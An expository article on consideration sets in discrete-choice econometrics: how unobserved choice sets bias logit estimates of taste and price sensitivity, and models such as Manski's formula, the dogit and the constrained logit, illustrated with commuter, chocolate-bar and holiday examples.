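# Consideration sets: inferring preferences when we do not know which options people had

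## What does a choice reveal when we do not know the options?

Economists, marketing researchers and transport planners usually learn what people want by watching what they choose. Their standard tool is the discrete-choice model, a statistical model of which option a person picks from several separate ones, such as cars, ways to get to work or health plans. To fit such a model, the analyst has to specify the options each person was choosing from, but often nobody recorded them. A shopper may never have heard of a brand, for example, or a bank may have turned a borrower away. A person's consideration set is the available options they actually weighed. Since the late 1960s, researchers in several fields have studied how to estimate tastes when these sets differ from person to person and the analyst cannot see them.

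Suppose that, of 100 people, 30 buy product A and 70 buy product B. This could happen because 30 people prefer A and 70 prefer B, or because all 100 prefer A but only 30 know it exists. If the maker of A told everyone about it, A's share would stay at 30% in the first case and rise to 100% in the second. It is also possible that 60 people know of A and half of them prefer it. Telling everyone would then raise A's share to 50%, provided that the other 40 have similar tastes.

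If some people may not know of B either, we can infer even less about preferences. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) shows that, in general, an analyst can reproduce any choice frequencies by supposing that each person considered only one option. Here 30 people would have considered only A and 70 only B, and their preferences could be anything.

### From choices to utilities

Economists call the inference from choices to tastes revealed preference. In its basic form, a person who picks x when she could have had y likes x at least as much as y. The inference depends on y having been available to her. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to go further and define preference by choice, with no reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy economists have largely not followed him. Hausman (2012), who criticises this view, quotes two economists who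 still treated choice and utility maximization as synonyms in 2008. The definition gives an awkward result in the A and B example, where seventy people would count as preferring B until the campaign and A the day after, even if they would have liked A better all along. The econometric work described here instead treats choices as evidence of underlying preferences.

That evidence is noisy, since two people who look alike to the analyst often choose differently. Random utility models deal with this by splitting the utility of each option into a measured part, V, which depends on things such as price and travel time, and a part that the analyst cannot see. Each person picks the option with the highest total, and because part of the total is hidden the analyst can only work out probabilities. Daniel McFadden, who won a Nobel prize in 2000 for developing the theory, recalled in Access Magazine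 that he drew on earlier work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. If the hidden parts are independent of one another and follow a certain skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities take the logit form. For a commuter with three ways to work:

share of car = exp(V_car) / (exp(V_car) + exp(V_bus) + exp(V_train))

Suppose the measured utilities are 1.61 for the car, 1.10 for the bus and 0.69 for the train. Their exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, so the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If the train line closes, the car's share rises to 5/8, or 62.5%, and the bus's to 3/8, or 37.5%. The ratio of car to bus is still 5 to 3. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it means that the ratio between two options' shares does not depend on what else is on offer. Rodríguez writes in his lecture notes that Luce, in 1959, started from IIA as an axiom and derived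 the logit formula from it.

IIA is convenient because it lets an analyst who knows the choice shares in a full set of options compute them for any smaller set. It can also give implausible answers. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works through the textbook case, in which commuters choose between a car and a blue bus, and the operator then adds an otherwise identical red bus. If commuters were evenly split at first, logit predicts that a third will drive and a third will take each bus. The car's share falls from a half to a third, although one would expect it to stay the same and the two buses to divide the original bus riders between them.

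The more important problem here arises when the analyst gets the list of options wrong. In the three-way example, suppose that half of the commuters have no car and divide 60 to 40 between bus and train, while the car owners still divide 50, 30 and 20 among car, bus and train. The overall shares are then 25% car, 45% bus and 30% train. An analyst who assumes that every commuter has a car will conclude that commuters prefer the bus to the car by nearly two to one, when the same people, given both, pick the car five times for every three times they pick the bus. (She will get the ratio of bus to train right, at 3 to 2, because everyone had both.) She would also forecast no change if every household got a car, because she assumes they all have one already, when in fact the car's share would double to 50%.

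Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, derive the general result that if an analyst using logit includes options that some people did not have, the estimates of taste are inconsistent, meaning that they do not approach the true values however much data the analyst collects. They also describe how easily this happens when researchers follow the common practice of giving every consumer the same list, such as all products above some market share, because the list includes products that at least some consumers could not choose.

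McFadden tested the method early on in a setting where people's options were hardly in doubt. Before BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, opened in the 1970s, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team used a survey of individual travellers to forecast 6.3%, and in 1975 the figure was 6.2%. He admits that they were partly right for the wrong reasons, since they overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. Crawford and his co-authors use the same commuters as their example of choice sets that are trivial to observe, since the options before BART were the car and the bus.

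### How an option drops out

A borrower's choice of lender illustrates four terms that need to be kept separate. Five lenders, A to E, operate in her town. Lender D would reject her, so her available set, the options she could actually obtain, is A, B, C and E. A comparison website shows her A, B, D and E, and the analyst has the website's records, so those four are the menu. She reads the terms of A and B and ignores the rest, so her consideration set is A and B. The choice set is the set she actually chose from, whatever excluded the other options. Here it is also A and B. The term is useful because an analyst can often tell that an option was missing without being able to tell why. The menu is an inaccurate guide to what she could get, because it includes D, which would reject her, and omits C, which would accept her.

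The menu can also exclude options that a person would otherwise have considered. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) models shoppers who have products in mind before they see the shelf. If a shopper would consider products 2, 3 and 4 but the shop does not stock 4, the shopper chooses between 2 and 3.

An option can be absent because of limited access, as when the shop does not stock it, the buyer cannot pay for it, or the seller refuses the buyer. It can also be absent because of limited attention. The person may never have heard of it, may have used a quick rule ("nothing over $30,000", "only the first page of results") that removed it before any real comparison, or may have accepted the default, the option she gets by doing nothing, without thinking. Options that take effort to find also belong with attention, since anyone who made the effort could have them, although if the effort needed is great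 enough, the effect is much the same as having no access.

This distinction affects which remedies can work. In the opening example, A's 30% share could also arise if all 100 people want A and know about it, but its seller turns 70 of them away. An information campaign would then leave the share at 30%, just as it would if only 30 people liked A. A failed campaign is therefore weak evidence about taste unless the analyst knows that the people it reached could have bought the product.

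Attention is also hard to separate from taste, because people decide what to look at partly by what they expect to like. In George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, each further search brings a smaller expected gain at the same cost, so a rational buyer stops before seeing everything. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) applies similar reasoning to brands. In this model, a consumer who has tried a brand keeps it under consideration if it raises the expected utility of the best option in her set by enough to outweigh the mental effort of thinking about one more brand each time she chooses.

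Their example is retsina, a Greek wine that tastes of resin, and I illustrate the rule with invented numbers. A drinker has a house red worth 10 to her at any meal. Retsina is worth 2 to her at nine meals out of ten and 20 at the tenth, when the food is Greek. If she considers both, she gets 10 nine times and 20 once, an average of 11. That is 1 more than the house red alone gives her, so retsina is worth considering if the effort of considering it takes away less than 1. She has no reason to consider a second red worth 9 at every meal, because the house red is always better, even though retsina is worth only 3.8 to her on average. Her consideration set depends on her tastes, but you couldn't predict it from a simple ranking of the wines from best to worst.

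An option's absence from the set may be a sign of dislike. A driver who hates diesel engines and never opens an advertisement for one has not considered diesel cars, but telling him more about them would change nothing. Most applied work partly assumes this problem away. Crawford and colleagues describe the usual assumption that the process that gives people their choice sets may depend on characteristics the analyst can observe and on what people expect, but not on the actual value of the unobserved part of their utility. This assumption is strong wherever people screen options by taste, but it has consequences that data could contradict. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models people who widen their consideration sets only from the options they currently rank highest, and constructs a case in which a change in preferences lowers the chance of choosing a particular option.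 That chance would have stayed constant if attention had been independent of preference.

### What the data could settle

Asking a million people instead of 100 would not resolve the A and B example. It would make the estimate of A's share very precise, but exactly 30% would still fit every account above. Econometricians call this an identification problem. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) frames the question as what we could learn about a quantity if we knew the whole distribution the data come from, so that there was no sampling error. The quantity is point identified if only one value fits both the data and the assumptions, and partially identified if a range of values does.

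In the example, suppose first that everyone considers B. The 30 people who bought A then chose it over B, so between 30% and 100% of people prefer A. Next, suppose a reliable survey finds that 60 of the 100 people considered A. Of those, 30 bought it and 30 did not. The other 40 could prefer either option, which narrows the range to between 30% and 70%. Finally, assume that considering A is unrelated to preferring it. Half of the 40 then prefer A, as in the group of 60, so the proportion is 50%.

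The survey data narrowed the range to forty points, but getting from there to a single number required an assumption that may well be false, because people who like things similar to A are more likely to have come across it. Molinari recommends starting with the data alone, then showing what each assumption adds. She quotes Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against the temptation to specify a model in a particular way just because it then produces an answer.

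Better evidence comes from something that changes which options people consider without changing what they prefer. Suppose the maker of product A mails a random half of households a notice stating only that A exists, and A's share is 50% among households that got the notice and 30% among the rest. If the notice affected only who considered A, then at least half of all people prefer A, and exactly half do if every recipient considered it. That condition on the notice is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that a variable affects one part of a model and not another. Random mailing does not guarantee it. A flattering photograph on the notice, for example, might have made people want A more and produced the same sales figures.

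Researchers can infer preferences in other ways, but each requires extra data or assumptions. *The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (2026) lists the main sources: records of what people looked at, changes in the menu or its order that are unrelated to taste, known probabilities of showing people unfamiliar options, or a model of attention that the analyst is prepared to defend. How much researchers must assume depends on how the data vary. For instance, *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) contains results that allow consideration to depend on preferences, provided that each option has its own variable, such as price, that varies separately from those of the other options.

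### From marketing to economics

Marketing researchers had the idea first. Howard and Sheth introduced the "evoked set" of brands in 1969, and studies over the next two decades repeatedly found that these sets were small. Hauser and Wernerfelt compiled the figures, which included a median of four shampoos, out of more than 30 on sale, and three deodorants. These measurements are rough. Some studies counted the brands a household had bought over a year or two rather than the brands it considered, and a second source in the same compilation puts the shampoo figure at 6.1. Hauser had also tried in 1978 to measure how much the sets matter. In his data, knowing a person's consideration set accounted for 78% of the uncertainty about choice that his model could explain, and a logit model of preferences accounted for the other 22%. Since people choose what to consider partly by taste, the 78% should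 not be read as the share of choice explained by ignorance of other options.

Charles Manski brought unobserved choice sets into random utility theory in 1977, with a formula that averages over the sets a person might have had. In *Incorporating random constraints in discrete models of choice set generation*, Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987) treated the limits on a traveller's options as random, because analysts understand those limits imperfectly and may lack data on them. Crawford and colleagues describe a long line of marketing and transport studies that follow Manski's approach, but the economic applications they list begin only in 2008. Manski's framework can hold almost any account of how choice sets arise. This generality is also a weakness, because tastes and sets can trade off against each other, as they do with A and B. To separate the two, later researchers have typically had to restrict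 preferences, restrict consideration, or require particular kinds of variation in the data, according to *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026).

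## How wrong are taste estimates that assume every option was considered?

Researchers who do not model choice sets often assume full consideration, meaning that every person weighed every option in the market. Their estimates of taste can then be too low, too high or even have the wrong sign. A single product is enough to show why. Suppose that shoppers can buy product A or buy nothing. Everyone considers buying nothing, which has a utility of 0, and A has a utility of v. Under logit, a shopper who considers A buys it with probability

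P = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v))

If a fraction φ of shoppers consider A, and they have the same tastes as everyone else, A's share among all shoppers is φP. An analyst who assumes full consideration treats this share as if it were P and works back to

inferred v = ln(φP / (1 − φP))

Let v be 1 and φ be 0.5. P is then 0.731, A's share is 0.366, and the inferred utility is ln(0.366/0.634), or −0.55. The analyst concludes that most shoppers prefer buying nothing to buying A, but nearly three in four would buy A if they considered it.

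She also underestimates price sensitivity. If a small price rise lowers v by d, A's share falls by φP(1 − P)d, which is 0.098d. In a logit model with a share of 0.366, the same fall in utility would reduce the share by 0.366 × 0.634 × d, or 0.232d. She therefore infers a price sensitivity of 0.098/0.232, or 42% of the true one. In general the factor is (1 − P)/(1 − φP), which is below 1 whenever φ is. Few shoppers leave when the price rises, because half of them never look at A's price and most of the others like A enough to pay a little more. But she takes a share of 37% to mean that many shoppers are close to indifferent, so she attributes the small loss to low price sensitivity.

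The same factor shrinks the estimated effect of every other characteristic of A, as long as none of them changes who considers A. The ratios between estimated effects are therefore about right, including how much people would pay for a better product.

### When price changes who looks

Price often affects consideration. A website that sorts products from cheapest to most expensive moves A down the page when its price goes up. But A's maker might also start an advertising campaign in the same month as it raises the price. Suppose that £1 is worth one unit of utility and that A's price rises by 10p, so that v falls from 1 to 0.9. Before the rise, 50% of shoppers considered A and 36.6% bought it. The table shows what a full-consideration analyst would infer for different changes in consideration.

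| Shoppers who consider A after the rise | Shoppers who buy A | Inferred price sensitivity, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 37.3% | −33% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 44% |
| 48.2% | 34.3% | 100% |
| 45% | 32.0% | 203% |

(The second row gives 44% rather than 42% because 10p is not a tiny change.) In the first row, shoppers appear to like paying more. In the third, a drop of less than two percentage points in consideration cancels the error, so the analyst gets the right answer by luck. Any larger drop makes people look more sensitive to price than they are. The analyst therefore cannot tell the direction of the error from the sales figures alone and needs to know how consideration changes with price.

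### Why product constants do not repair the model

With several products, the error takes the form of a violation of IIA, logit's rule of fixed ratios between shares. Crawford and colleagues show this by rewriting the true model in terms of the analyst's list. Suppose that a person really chose from a set C, and that the analyst gives her a longer list L. Her true probability of choosing option j is

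exp(V_j − ln π) / (sum of exp(V) over L)

where π is the sum of exp(V) over C divided by the sum over L. In words, π is the probability that she would pick one of the options she really had if someone offered her the whole list. If C and L are the same, π is 1 and the extra term disappears. Otherwise an ordinary logit leaves out a term that it needs.

The commuters in the earlier example have exponentiated utilities of 5, 3 and 2 for car, bus and train. For the half without a car, π is 5/10, so the correction adds 0.69 to the utility of both the bus and the train. For car owners it adds nothing. The correction changes with the bus fare because π depends on the utilities, so leaving it out distorts the estimated effect of the fare.

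Analysts often give each product its own constant, or fixed effect, to capture its general appeal. But the constant for the bus is the same for every commuter, while the missing term varies across commuters and occasions. Constants can make the model match the overall shares of 25% car, 45% bus and 30% train exactly, but it will still forecast badly. If the train closes, the fitted logit keeps the ratio of car to bus at 25 to 45 and predicts that 35.7% will drive. Only 31.25% will, because all train users without cars have to take the bus.

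### How large the error gets in simulations

Crawford and his co-authors measured the error on artificial data, for which they knew the true tastes. They simulated 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options, and set the effect of one characteristic on utility to 2. They then fitted a logit with product constants, assuming everyone had all five options, and repeated this 20 times for each scenario.

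When 10% of people lacked one randomly chosen option, the estimated effect was 11% too low on average. This shortfall rose to 26% when 30% of people were affected and 36% when 50% were. Taking more options away from the same 30% of people increased it further, to 57% when they had only two of the five options. When 10% of people instead lacked the option that would have been best for them, the shortfall ranged from 17% to 37%, depending on how much better that option was than the next best.

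A more flexible model, the mixed logit, did not solve the problem. It lets the effect of a characteristic vary from person to person. Everyone in the simulation had identical tastes, so the true standard deviation of the effect was zero. With 30% of people restricted to two options, the mixed logit estimated a standard deviation of about 0.9 and still put the average effect 24% too low. The apparent differences in taste came from differences in the options people had. This is worrying because applied researchers often read such a spread as evidence that consumers want different things.

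In further simulations, some people screened options or searched for them at a cost. The average error was 40% when 30% of people screened and 53% when 30% searched, compared with 26% when 30% lacked one random option. The screening result is hard to apply to price because the simulated people refused to consider options with too much of a characteristic they liked, whereas a shopper with a price ceiling rules out options with too much of something she dislikes.

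Giving the logit each person's true choice set reduced the error to below 1% in every scenario. But even a perfect record of the sets would not be enough if the options people get depend on tastes that the analyst cannot see. Suppose a travel agent shows a luxury hotel only to clients who seem to want one, and 80% of them book it. The analyst knows exactly who saw the hotel, but she would be wrong to expect 80% of the other clients to book it if they were shown it. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) proposes treating the set as information about the person, so that "someone who was offered this hotel" enters the model as age or income might. It also proposes grouping people who received similar sets.

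### Chocolate bars in Britain

In the same survey paper, Crawford and colleagues also apply their methods to real purchases. They used records of 130,304 purchase occasions from 532 British women, who logged the snacks they bought for immediate consumption between 2009 and 2014 at newsagents, vending machines, chain stores and other small outlets. More than 100 chocolate products were on the market at any time, and even the most popular, KitKat, had a share of only 3.7%. They estimated a separate price sensitivity for each woman and measured her exposure to television advertising by matching the times of the advertisements to what she reported watching.

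They then compared lists of options. The complete list held every bar on sale in the type of outlet where the woman was shopping, which could be as many as 90. The shorter lists held only bars that she had bought before, on the reasoning that she must at least know about those. (Building lists from past purchases is one of several ways to estimate tastes without modelling how choice sets form.) The original article defined these lists in a way that made the estimator inconsistent. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in a *Correction*, fixed the definition and re-estimated the model, with these results:

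| Bars on the list | Mean price coefficient | Mean advertising coefficient | Value of more advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bars in that type of outlet | −1.740 | 0.165 | 52.5p |
| All bars she had bought before | −0.775 | 0.047 | 35.2p |
| Bars she had bought in the last 12 months | −0.600 | 0.029 | 25.9p |

The last column shows how much more a bar is worth to the average woman when her exposure to its advertising rises by one standard deviation. The average bar cost 58p, so the estimated rise is 90% of the average price with the complete list and 45% with the 12-month list.

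If the women had considered every bar and the logit were otherwise correct, the lists should have produced the same coefficients apart from sampling error. For about two-thirds of the women, the price coefficients from the complete list and from all past purchases differed significantly at the 1% level. This is good evidence that something is wrong with the complete-list model, but weaker evidence that limited consideration is the cause, because the coefficients can also differ when the model describes tastes badly, as the authors acknowledge.

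Here, assuming full consideration seems to overstate price sensitivity, by a factor of nearly three if the 12-month figure is right. In the simulations with randomly missing options, it understated price sensitivity. The two results are compatible. In the one-product example, overstatement occurs when a higher price makes people less likely to consider a product, and shoppers may well notice a bar on promotion that they would otherwise have missed. But nobody recorded what these women looked at, so this explanation is a guess. The shorter lists may also give too low a figure, because the corrected method uses only the occasions when a woman bought something she had bought before. It drops the occasions when she tried a new bar, and she may have responded most strongly to a low price on some of those.

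The advertising result is easier to interpret. The value of advertising is a ratio of two effects, and random gaps in consideration would have shrunk both by about the same proportion, leaving the ratio almost unchanged. Instead, the value halved when it was estimated from past purchases. The authors explain that advertising makes people notice a bar and also makes them like it more, and the complete-list estimate combines the two. A woman already knows the bars she has bought, so the estimate from past purchases mostly reflects liking.

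### Substitutes that a survey leaves out

An analyst's list of options can also be too short, though under logit this need not matter. If she drops the train users from the commuter data and studies only car owners who chose the car or the bus, the ratio is still 5 to 3. Problems arise when she keeps people who chose a missing option but records them as having chosen something else.

This can easily happen in stated-preference surveys, which ask people to choose between hypothetical products. Many of these surveys let respondents say they would buy none of the products. The analyst then assumes that these respondents prefer to keep their money, although some may be thinking of a similar product they can already buy. DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz (2009), in *The Effect of Consumers’ Real-World Choice Sets on Inferences from Stated Preference Surveys*, built a model that allows for these real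 substitutes. They point out that the researcher needs to know only which substitutes exist, not which one each respondent would have picked. Comparing their model with the standard one on survey data, they found that ignoring the substitutes could noticeably bias estimates of welfare, meaning how much better or worse off a change would make people.

Suppose a survey offers a visit to a new park, with a utility of 1, or staying at home, with a utility of 0. Among respondents with no other park nearby, 73% choose the visit. The rest already have a park that is just as good, and only 42% of them choose the new one. If the two groups are of equal size, the survey records 58%. An analyst who overlooks the existing parks will predict that 58% of people would visit a new park in a town that has none, when the true figure is 73%. The omission would do little harm if every respondent had the same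 substitute and the new park were meant for places like theirs, because turning down the new park would then be worth more to everyone.

### When the error is small

Wrongly adding options does little damage if people would hardly ever have chosen them, since π is then close to 1. In the one-product example, too, with half of shoppers considering A, the analyst recovers 97% of the true price sensitivity if only 5% of those who consider A buy it, but only 18% if 90% do. In the 5% case, her estimate of A's utility is still about 0.7 too low, but this error is in the product constant, so she can ignore it if she only wants to know how people respond to price.

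Comparisons between options that the same people considered are also fairly safe. Crawford and colleagues describe a market in which some people choose actively among all the products and the rest end up with the default. If half of all people are active, and they split 40% to product A, 20% to product B and 40% to the default, the overall shares are 20%, 10% and 70%. The ratio of A to B is still 2 to 1, so an analyst who compares A with B correctly infers how much people like one relative to the other. If she compares either with the default, she will greatly overestimate how much people like the default. The size of that error changes as the products improve or get cheaper, which distorts the estimated effects of quality and price when she follows a few products over many periods.

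How much the error matters also depends on what the estimate is for. In the last row of the price table, the analyst overstates shoppers' dislike of higher prices by a factor of two, yet her model reproduces the fall in sales from 36.6% to 32.0%. A seller could use the model to forecast sales after another small price rise, provided that price keeps affecting consideration as it did before, but a regulator could not use it to measure how much the price rise hurts shoppers.

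## How can an unobserved choice set be built into a choice model?

If the analyst in the commuter example knew who had a car, she could give each person the right list of options, and an ordinary logit would work. Transport planners often try to do this with fixed rules. Morikawa (1995), in *A Hybrid Probabilistic Choice Set Model with Compensatory and Noncompensatory Choice Rules*, gives two typical ones: a person without a licence or a car cannot drive alone, and a person who lives more than half a mile from the nearest bus stop cannot take the bus. The first rule is fairly safe, but the second is not, because some people will walk 0.6 miles to a bus stop and the analyst does not know who they are. Asking them may not help much. In Baltimore, O'Neil and Nelson (1981), in *An Assessment of Empirical Choice Set Formation*, got 30 usable observations from 966 interviews.

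The alternative is to accept that the set is unknown and to give each possible set a probability. Manski's 1977 formula does this:

P(j) = sum of Q(C) × P(j | C), over every set C that contains j

Here Q(C) is the probability that a person's choice set is C, and P(j | C) is the probability that she picks j from C, usually a logit. This is a two-stage choice-set model, in which the set is first drawn from the distribution Q and the person then picks the best option in it.

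Three options can form seven sets: three with one option, three with two, and one with all three. Four of the seven contain the car, so

P(car) = Q({car}) + Q({car, bus}) × P(car | car, bus) + Q({car, train}) × P(car | car, train) + Q({car, bus, train}) × P(car | car, bus, train)

In the commuter example, the choice set was either all three modes or only bus and train, each with probability one half. The bus's share is therefore ½ × 30% + ½ × 60% = 45%, as before. An analyst who has estimated both stages can also change the first, for example to forecast what would happen if every household had a car. Crawford and colleagues consider this essential when a policy would change which options people have.

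The difficulty is the number of possible sets. Even with three options, the analyst has six free set probabilities to estimate (the seventh follows because they sum to one), and the market shares supply only two free numbers. With J options there are 2^J − 1 possible sets, or 1,023 for ten options and 1,048,575 for twenty. Every practical version of the model therefore restricts the first stage.

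### One probability for each option

The most common restriction is that each option j enters the set with its own probability, φ_j, independently of the others. Twenty options then need twenty probabilities instead of about a million. If the probabilities are 0.5 for the car, 0.8 for the bus and 0.6 for the train, a person has the car and the bus but not the train with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 16%.

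The same arithmetic gives a 4% chance (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4) that a person has no options. But everyone in the data chose something, so the analyst removes the empty set and divides the other probabilities by 0.96:

Q(C) = (product of φ_j for options in C) × (product of 1 − φ_k for options outside C) / (1 − product of 1 − φ_k for all options)

| Choice set | Probability before correction | Probability after correction | Share of this group who drive |
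|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4% | 4.2% | 100% |
| Bus | 16% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Train | 6% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Car, bus | 16% | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| Car, train | 6% | 6.3% | 71.4% |
| Bus, train | 24% | 25% | 0% |
| Car, bus, train | 24% | 25% | 50% |

Weighting the last column by the one before it gives the car a share of 31.5%. The correction slightly changes what φ means, since 52% rather than 50% of the people in the data have the car in their set. The correction is unnecessary if one option, such as walking or buying nothing, is always in the set.

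Independence is a strong assumption. Bierlaire, Hurtubia and Flötteröd (2009), in *An analysis of the implicit choice set generation*, point out that people may exclude several options for the same reason. For example, a commuter who refuses to walk far may drop both the bus and the train. A second problem is that analysts usually use a logit formula for φ, which never gives exactly zero, so every set gets some probability, including sets that a particular person could not have had. Crawford and colleagues show that this makes the estimates inconsistent. *Comparison of Fully Probabilistic and Partially Probabilistic Choice Set Models*, a study of commuters in Chennai, treats some people as certain to consider a mode and others as considering it with some probability. This model fitted the data and predicted the modes' shares better than one that treated everyone's consideration as uncertain.

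### Random constraints

The probabilities φ can depend on things the analyst observes. In the random constraints of Swait and Ben-Akiva, φ_j is the chance that option j satisfies a person's limits. Ben-Akiva and Boccara developed the approach in *Discrete choice models with latent choice sets* (1995). Bierlaire and colleagues give an example in which people rule out driving if the journey takes too long:

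φ_car = 1 / (1 + exp(ω × (hours − 3)))

Suppose the threshold is three hours, meaning that half of people consider a drive of that length. The parameter ω measures how sharp the threshold is. When ω is 1, 73% of people consider a two-hour drive and 27% consider a four-hour one. When ω is 10, almost everyone considers the two-hour drive and almost nobody considers the four-hour one. The analyst estimates the threshold and ω along with people's tastes.

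When there are several constraints, an option has to satisfy all of them, so their probabilities multiply. If a train is within a person's limit on cost with probability 0.9 and within her limit on walking distance with probability 0.5, it enters her set with probability 0.45. A cheap ticket cannot make up for a station that is too far away at this stage, but a lower fare can offset a longer walk in the second stage, where both enter the same utility.

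In 2001 Swait instead made the probability of a set rise with the utility that a person could expect from the best option in it, so the analyst does not need to decide which characteristics limit people's options. But adding an option never lowers the expected utility of the best one. If the unobserved part of utility is equally variable in every set, the full set is therefore always the most probable, which seems wrong for a commuter who has no car.

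### Avoiding the full sum

Independence reduces the number of probabilities to estimate, but the analyst still has to sum over every possible set. Importance sampling replaces that sum with an average over a manageable number of randomly drawn sets. The analyst draws each set C from a convenient distribution g, computes P(j | C), and multiplies it by Q(C)/g(C), so a set that is twice as probable under the model as under g counts double. Fitting the model requires trying many values of φ. The analyst can use the same draws each time and change only the weights, so the estimated choice probability varies smoothly with φ instead of jumping whenever a new draw adds or removes an option.

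Crawford and colleagues describe how Goeree used this method in 2008 to estimate demand for more than 2,100 personal computer products. The method made the calculation feasible, but she still had to assume that each product entered the set independently and that φ followed a logit. The method works badly if g rarely produces the sets that matter, because a few heavily weighted draws then determine the answer.

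Morikawa avoids listing the possible sets. A person chooses option i if i is in her set and every other option either is missing from the set or has lower utility. Given the hidden part of i's utility, whether one rival meets this condition is independent of whether the others do. The analyst can therefore multiply one term per rival, φ_j × P(j is worse than i) + (1 − φ_j), where φ_j is the probability that j is in her set, and average the product over the hidden part of i's utility. This single integral replaces the sum over possible sets, and Morikawa checks that the two agree for three options.

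Morikawa applied this to a survey of 600 Japanese college students who had chosen among 18 regions for a holiday, which would otherwise have meant handling 262,143 possible choice sets. A region entered a student's set if it was attractive enough and appeared often enough in guidebooks and travel advertisements. The model fitted better than a logit with all 18 regions, but the estimates depended heavily on how he estimated the first stage. When he used lists of the regions that students said they had wanted to visit, the taste coefficients were roughly seven to eleven times as large as when he estimated both stages from choices alone. Logit coefficients measure tastes relative to the hidden part of utility, so the two versions differ in how much of a student's choice they attribute to the measured characteristics. Morikawa preferred the version based on choices alone because he doubted that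 the lists were the students' true choice sets.

### Captive travellers and the dogit

A simpler approach divides travellers into those who have every option and those who have only one, whom transport planners call captive. With 20 options, this leaves 21 possible sets. *Captivity and Choice in Travel-Behavior Models* (1980) recommended dropping captives from the data, on the grounds that they bias the coefficients and forecasts in ways that nobody can correct afterwards. But an analyst can do this only if she knows which travellers are captive.

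The dogit model, which Gaudry and Dagenais (1979) introduced in *The dogit model*, does not require her to know. It gives each option j a captivity parameter θ_j, which is zero or more. Let Θ be the sum of these parameters. A fraction θ_j/(1 + Θ) of people are captive to j, and the remaining 1/(1 + Θ) choose freely among all the options. If L_j is the logit share of j among free choosers, Manski's formula becomes

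P(j) = θ_j/(1 + Θ) + L_j/(1 + Θ) = (θ_j + L_j)/(1 + Θ)

Suppose people like the bus and the car equally, so L is 0.5 for both, and θ is 0.25 for the bus and 0 for the car. One person in five (0.25/1.25) is captive to the bus. The bus's share is (0.25 + 0.5)/1.25, or 60%. A plain logit fitted to this share would give the bus a utility 0.41 higher than the car's, even though people like the two equally.

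A single share cannot distinguish the two explanations, but they lead to different forecasts when the bus gets worse:

| Fall in the utility of the bus | Bus share if a fifth are captive | Bus share if people prefer the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 36% |
| 2 | 30% | 17% |
| 4 | 21% | 3% |

With captives, the bus's share never falls below 20%, however bad the service. In principle, an analyst could look for this floor in data from places with very bad bus services. But if bus services differ only a little, a logit without captives but with a slightly weaker response to fares and travel times will fit almost as well, and the estimate of θ will depend mostly on the assumed shape of the logit curve.

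Captives also break IIA. Suppose a new tram attracts a third of the free choosers, taking equally from the bus and the car. The bus falls from 60% to 46.7% and the car from 40% to 26.7%, so their ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.75. Gaudry and Dagenais presented this as an advantage of the dogit, since IIA can hold for some pairs of options, such as two modes without captives, and fail for others.

θ can be read as a count of people with no alternative, but the formula has other interpretations. Gaudry and Dagenais suggest that it may combine compulsory and discretionary behaviour. In the example, everyone might have to take the bus on one trip in five and choose freely on the other four. Bordley (1990), in *The dogit model is applicable even without perfectly captive buyers*, derives the same formula from a model of brand loyalty over two periods, in which no buyer needs to be completely tied to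 one brand. The interpretation affects who bears a rise in bus fares. If a fifth of travellers have no alternative, they cannot avoid the increase at all, whereas everyone bears some of it if they all have to take the bus on a fifth of their trips.

### When captivity depends on the person

The basic dogit makes everyone equally likely to be captive, although a household without a car is far more likely to depend on the bus. An analyst can allow for this by making θ depend on traits. Suppose that

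θ_bus = exp(−3 × number of cars)

and that free choosers still split evenly between the bus and the car. (People without a car of their own might still get a lift.) For households with no car, θ is 1, so half of people are captive and 75% take the bus. For households with one car, θ is 0.05, so about 5% are captive and 52% take the bus.

Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *Empirical test of a constrained choice discrete model*, estimated the parametrized logit captivity model, which generalises the dogit, on journeys to work in São Paulo in 1977. They found it more flexible than the dogit in theory and on the data. They also compared its predictions with those of an ordinary logit for how travellers would respond to changes in travel times, costs and incomes.

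A forecast based on traits can still go wrong if people acquired those traits because of their tastes. Some people have no car because they like taking the bus, and many of them would keep taking it if they were given a car. In the example, the analyst predicts that bus use will fall by 23 percentage points among households that get a first car. If part of the gap in bus use between households with and without cars reflects taste, the actual fall will be smaller.

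### Lowering utility instead of removing options

Another group of models keeps every option in the set and lowers the utility of those the person may not have considered. If the analyst knew the set, she could add ln(1) = 0 to the utility of each option in it and ln(0), or minus infinity, to each option outside it, and the logit would give the right choice probabilities. In 2001 Cascetta and Papola proposed adding ln φ instead, where φ is the probability that the person considers the option. They designed their implicit availability/perception model for route choice, where people may be only partly aware of a path. Martínez, Aguila and Hurtubia extended it in 2009 to the constrained multinomial logit, in which φ depends on limits such as a maximum walking distance. The computation for these models grows linearly with the number of options, not exponentially.

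Bierlaire and colleagues, who include one of the developers of the constrained logit, tested how closely it approximates Manski's formula. Their simplest case has two options, the first always available and the second considered with probability φ. The probability of choosing the first option is

- (1 − φ) + φ × exp(V1)/(exp(V1) + exp(V2)) in the two-stage model
- exp(V1)/(exp(V1) + φ × exp(V2)) in the penalty model

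With φ at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Utility of option 2 minus utility of option 1 | Choose option 1, two-stage model | Choose option 1, penalty model |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94% | 94% |
| 0 | 75% | 67% |
| 2 | 56% | 21% |
| 4 | 51% | 4% |

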